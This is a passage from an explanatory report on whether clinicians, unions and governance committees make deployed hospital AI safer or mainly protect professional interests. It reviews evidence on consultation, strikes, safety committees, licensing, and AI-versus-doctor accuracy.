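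Works councils also have a say over health protection at work, which might let them limit the number of alarms per shift by arguing that too many cause harmful stress. Patients would benefit if nurses then had time to answer each alarm properly. But these rights do not let the council demand that the alert miss fewer cases. Many German hospitals are also outside the works council law, because public and church-run hospitals have separate rules for staff representation.

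### Can Washington override the state laws?

American federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for Congress to replace many state rules with a national standard.

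An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In October 2026, Reed Smith still listed AB 1979 and SB 503 as taking effect on January 1, 2027.

SB 503 looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the executive order specifically criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. AB 1979 is closer to the states' traditional power to decide who may practise medicine or nursing. If a court struck it down, hospitals would no longer have the duty to take reasonable steps, but California's older licensing laws would still stop an AI from practising as a doctor.

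## Does their involvement make deployed AI safer, and when does it serve the profession instead?

People who want doctors and nurses to have a say over AI usually argue that it will make patients safer. Nobody appears to have tested that claim directly by comparing error rates, bias or patient outcomes between hospitals where clinicians or unions helped set the checks and hospitals where they didn't. Shah and colleagues note that even accounts of how hospitals oversee AI in routine use are rare.

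The nearest evidence concerns older software, hospital unions and workplace safety committees.

### Consulting clinicians about software

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials of software that gave clinicians advice, such as reminders to test a patient's blood sugar. The software improved care or patients' health in 94 of the trials (58%). Developers had consulted local users in 19% of the successful trials and 18% of the unsuccessful ones. The odds ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 2.48), where 1 means no difference, so consultation could have halved the odds of success or more than doubled them.

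This result is disappointing for advocates of involvement, but it applies only partly to AI. All the trials date from before 2010. The users helped to write the software's advice but had no stated role in testing the software or deciding when to switch it off. If a trial report didn't mention consultation, Roshanov and colleagues assumed that the developers hadn't consulted anyone, and the original researchers answered requests to check such details for only 57% of the trials.

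In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found that, across 55 studies, clinicians used these systems on about 34% of the occasions when they could have. Checking beforehand that the necessary patient data existed and were good enough predicted higher use, but consulting local users did not. Nurses often know why data are late or missing, so a hospital may gain more by asking them about this than by holding a general consultation.

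Results from nursing homes and similar facilities are just as mixed. *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities* covers nine evaluations of tools that staff or other interested people helped develop. Two found clear benefits, four had mixed results and three found no significant effect.

Research on AI itself mostly measures whether staff like the product. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff helped design or test AI. Many of these studies reported that the software was easier to use and understand. But most developers never explicitly discussed fairness or bias with the participants, and they generally kept decisions about the model to themselves. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review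 of 18 studies, found that projects involving front-line staff reported smoother rollouts and more trust. Trust is a poor measure of safety, though, because people who trust an alert may check it less carefully.

One experiment came closer to measuring bias. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, asked 35 health care experts to improve training data that had too few examples of some groups. Software can fill such gaps with synthetic patients, but some are medically impossible, such as an obese person with a body mass index under 18. The experts could set limits on what the software generated and discard implausible records. Their work made the data more representative without making the model less accurate. The study didn't compare the experts with engineers doing the same job, and it took place before deployment.

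The OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in 2022. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, so consultation may not be the cause. The surveys didn't cover hospitals or measure safety for customers.

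### Hospital unions and strikes

The best evidence that unions help patients comes from California. *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2016) compared hospitals where nurses voted for a union with hospitals where they voted against one, using patients' records from 1996 to 2005. The hospitals with unions did better on 12 of 13 outcomes that may depend on nursing, such as pressure ulcers and pneumonia caught in hospital. An earlier version of the study put the average improvement at about 6% of a standard deviation, which is small. The three largest improvements were between 15% and 60% of the usual rate.

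Hospitals tended to have union elections after their care had been getting worse, so some might have recovered anyway. Comparing hospitals where the union won with those where it lost helps rule this out, but the union won at 39 and lost at only 11. The biggest improvements came in the year of the vote. A first contract often takes more than a year to negotiate, so contract clauses probably don't explain the early gains. Nurses may have become more willing to speak up, or managers more willing to listen.

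In nursing homes, by contrast, staff hours fell after workers unionised and the quality of care didn't change, according to the Carlson School's *A Fresh—and Data-Driven—Look at the Effects of Unionization*. Neither study involved AI, and a union that improves nursing care may still choose a poor alert threshold.

Unions get much of their bargaining power from the threat to strike, and strikes can harm patients. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) found that patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004 were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to return within 30 days. If 2% of patients normally die, an 18.3% increase means one extra death for about every 270 patients admitted.

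An AI clause won through a strike would have to prevent more deaths than the strike caused for patients to benefit overall. Nurses seldom strike over AI alone, so it would be unfair to attribute all of the strike's deaths to the clause. But a union that wants safer AI still has good reason to try information requests and committee seats before striking.

### Lessons from workplace safety committees

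An AI governance group that includes nurses resembles a joint safety committee of workers and managers. British officials used to claim that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had less than half as many injuries. The figure came from a 1995 analysis of 432 private manufacturing sites, which estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 workers where managers handled safety alone and 4.9 where unions chose all the committee's worker members.

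Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to repeat the analysis and got 5.1 and 4.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The original model had 42 variables, some of which described only a few sites, so small changes in how researchers classified them could change the results. Nichols and colleagues still thought the evidence supported the broader conclusion that managers shouldn't handle safety alone.

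Pennsylvania gives firms with a certified joint committee 5% off their workplace injury insurance. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found that injuries fell no faster in these firms than in others. Injuries did fall in firms that trained their committee members, as the programme required, but many firms broke this rule and others. A malpractice insurer that offered a discount for having an AI committee could get the same result unless it checked whether the members had any training.

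Randomised experiments are more encouraging. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 clothing companies and 84 of their suppliers' factories in Bangladesh. At a randomly chosen half of the factories, the companies enforced a law requiring safety committees. Stronger committees brought small improvements in safety without reducing wages or productivity, but factories with poor management didn't improve. In a much larger experiment, *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (2026), researchers encouraged managers and workers to cooperate on safety across 12,761 small and medium-sized firms. Accidents became rarer and less severe without the firms needing more workers.

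A committee may work even in a hospital without a union. The *Research summary* from Canada's Labour Program reports no evidence that committees in workplaces without unions were less effective at reducing injuries or illnesses.

However, a factory worker on a safety committee may be the next person to get hurt, whereas faulty AI in a hospital usually hurts patients. The accident studies therefore can't show how well nurses on a governance group would look after someone else's interests.

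### Do professions guard their jobs and fees?

Doctors and nurses earn their living from work that AI might do, so they may say a rule is for safety when it mainly protects their income. Research on occupational licensing, which restricts who may do a job, gives this suspicion some support. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found that tighter state restrictions on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the restrictions reduced infant deaths.

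Licensing has sometimes saved lives, though. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues found that licensing midwives cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7% when American states and cities introduced it in the early twentieth century.

A rule can also protect both jobs and patients. Unions often link AI to staffing levels, as nurses did in their contracts at Allegheny General and Montefiore. Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014) studied surgical patients in 300 hospitals across nine European countries and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in the odds of dying within 30 days. A union's financial interest in staffing is a good reason to have its evidence checked independently, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

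Professional freedom and patients' interests may conflict more when clinicians override software. In the trials that Roshanov and colleagues analysed, software that required clinicians to give a reason for overriding it was more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of about 11. Only 14% of the trials had this feature, so the confidence interval was wide (2 to 64) and the true effect may be far smaller. But a union that won clinicians the right to override without giving a reason might be bargaining away a simple safeguard.

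Making alerts too hard to override is also dangerous. Roshanov and colleagues describe an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called them instead. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed.

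### When AI does better alone

If AI makes fewer mistakes without a doctor, a rule that gives a person the final say could lead to more deaths. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Access to GPT-4 barely raised their scores, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. In a 2025 trial, the same team tested 92 doctors on decisions about how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

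Brodeur and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview model and two experienced doctors on records from real emergency patients in Boston. At triage, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for the doctors. The best models in late 2026 are much stronger than o1-preview, so the gap on written cases has probably grown.

But in these studies the AI worked from information that people had already collected, and real clinics are a harder test. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where software warned clinicians about possible mistakes but left decisions to them. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped run the study.

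The clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits that initially triggered a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the software, but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Errors were more common in visits that ended with a serious warning still showing. Some of those cases may have been harder, but the result suggests clinicians were often wrong to leave a warning unresolved.

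Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians tell an AI can make its advice better or worse. A hospital therefore needs to test its staff and its software together.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes sorting cases by whether the clinician, the AI, both or neither got them right. Suppose a doctor and an AI each decide separately whether 1,000 patients need treatment. (The numbers are invented.)

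| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 850 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 70 | 20 |

If a doctor working alone makes 90 mistakes and an AI makes 80 on the same cases, with 20 mistakes in common, they disagree in 130 cases. The AI is right in 70 of those. A doctor who sees the AI's answer and always knows which of the two to believe would make only the 20 shared mistakes. But giving the doctor the final say leads to fewer mistakes than always following the AI only if the doctor settles more than 70 of the disagreements correctly. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, there is no known published count of this kind for a language model on a hospital's own cases.

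Until hospitals have those counts, keeping a person in charge is a reasonable default, partly because a bad software update could affect every patient at once. But some existing human checks already look unnecessary. Sweden's MASAI trial, which reported its final results in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening by two radiologists or to screening in which AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no higher. This better arrangement complies with a rule that at least one radiologist must read every scan, but not with a rule that requires two.

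### Skill, delay and approval after the fact

Clinicians may lack the skill to judge the evidence. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors and medical students how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. The answer is about 2%, because the test would flag about 50 healthy people for each sick one. Only 14 people got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

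Someone who makes that mistake could badly misjudge a sepsis alert. The hospital should add a statistician to the governance group and train its other members, because training separated the successful committees in Pennsylvania from the rest. Engineers also need help, as shown by the algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs.

Involving staff can also delay a useful tool. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an alert has a 90% chance of preventing one death a month and a 10% chance of causing one extra death a month, which the hospital would take a year to notice. A staff review that catches half of all harmful alerts would save 0.6 lives on average (10% × 50% × 12). If the review delays the alert by a month, the delay would lose 0.9 lives (90% × 1), so the hospital would do better without the review. A two-week delay would lose 0.45 lives, so the review would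 be worth doing. A review during local acceptance testing adds no delay.

Leaving staff out can also waste time. General practitioners found that CanRisk, a tool for predicting breast and ovarian cancer, took longer to complete than a normal appointment. *From bedside to bench* suggests that involving staff earlier and more intensively might have reduced the problem. A developer could have found the problem by watching a GP use the tool for one morning.

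At worst, a committee approves what managers have already decided. Rambach and colleagues cite research showing that developers can use consultation to justify finished designs. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* argues that patients' involvement can also have little effect if nobody has a duty to act on their advice. A hospital could publish how many AI products its committee has reviewed and how many it has changed, delayed or rejected. Representatives should also be free to publish a dissent, so that managers can't present their attendance as agreement.

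### Testing a rule for self-interest

Three questions help to show whether a proposed rule protects patients or the people who propose it:

1. Does it name a harm that someone can measure?
2. Does it hold people to the same standard as the AI?
3. Does it lapse if the evidence changes?

Here are two invented rules. Rule A requires a hospital to suspend its sepsis alert on any ward where patients with sepsis wait longer for antibiotics than they did before the alert was introduced. The rule expires after a year unless the governance group renews it using new figures. Rule B forbids any ward that uses AI monitoring from having fewer nurses than it had before the monitoring began.

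| Question | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm? | Yes, delay before antibiotics | No, it counts nurses and ignores what happens to patients |
| Same standard for people? | Yes, the same delay with and without the alert | No, a ward without AI can cut the same number of nurses |
| Lapses with new evidence? | Yes, after a year unless renewed | No |

Rule A is a safety rule. As written, rule B protects jobs, although staffing research suggests it might protect patients too. The union could rewrite rule B to say that no ward, with or without AI, may have more than five patients per nurse unless a trial shows that patients do as well with six. Nurses might then lose jobs if the AI worked, so a union that cared mainly about jobs would probably prefer the original version.

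Rule B may still be fair to bargain for, as long as nobody presents it as purely a matter of patient safety. Some good rules also fail the test. For example, patients may have a right to know that AI helped write their notes, even if nobody can measure the harm of not telling them.

Passing the test doesn't make a rule sensible either. A governance group could require that a sepsis alert never miss a case. That rule names a measurable harm, but it would exclude every alert on the market. The second question shows the problem, because no ward of nurses could meet that standard.

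Hospitals and software makers should also have to explain what harm to patients their restrictions prevent, and whether evidence of how well the AI performs would change them. For example, a vendor's contract might forbid a hospital to publish the error rate of an AI alert. Such a clause isn't tied to any harm to patients, and it would stay in force however badly the alert performed.
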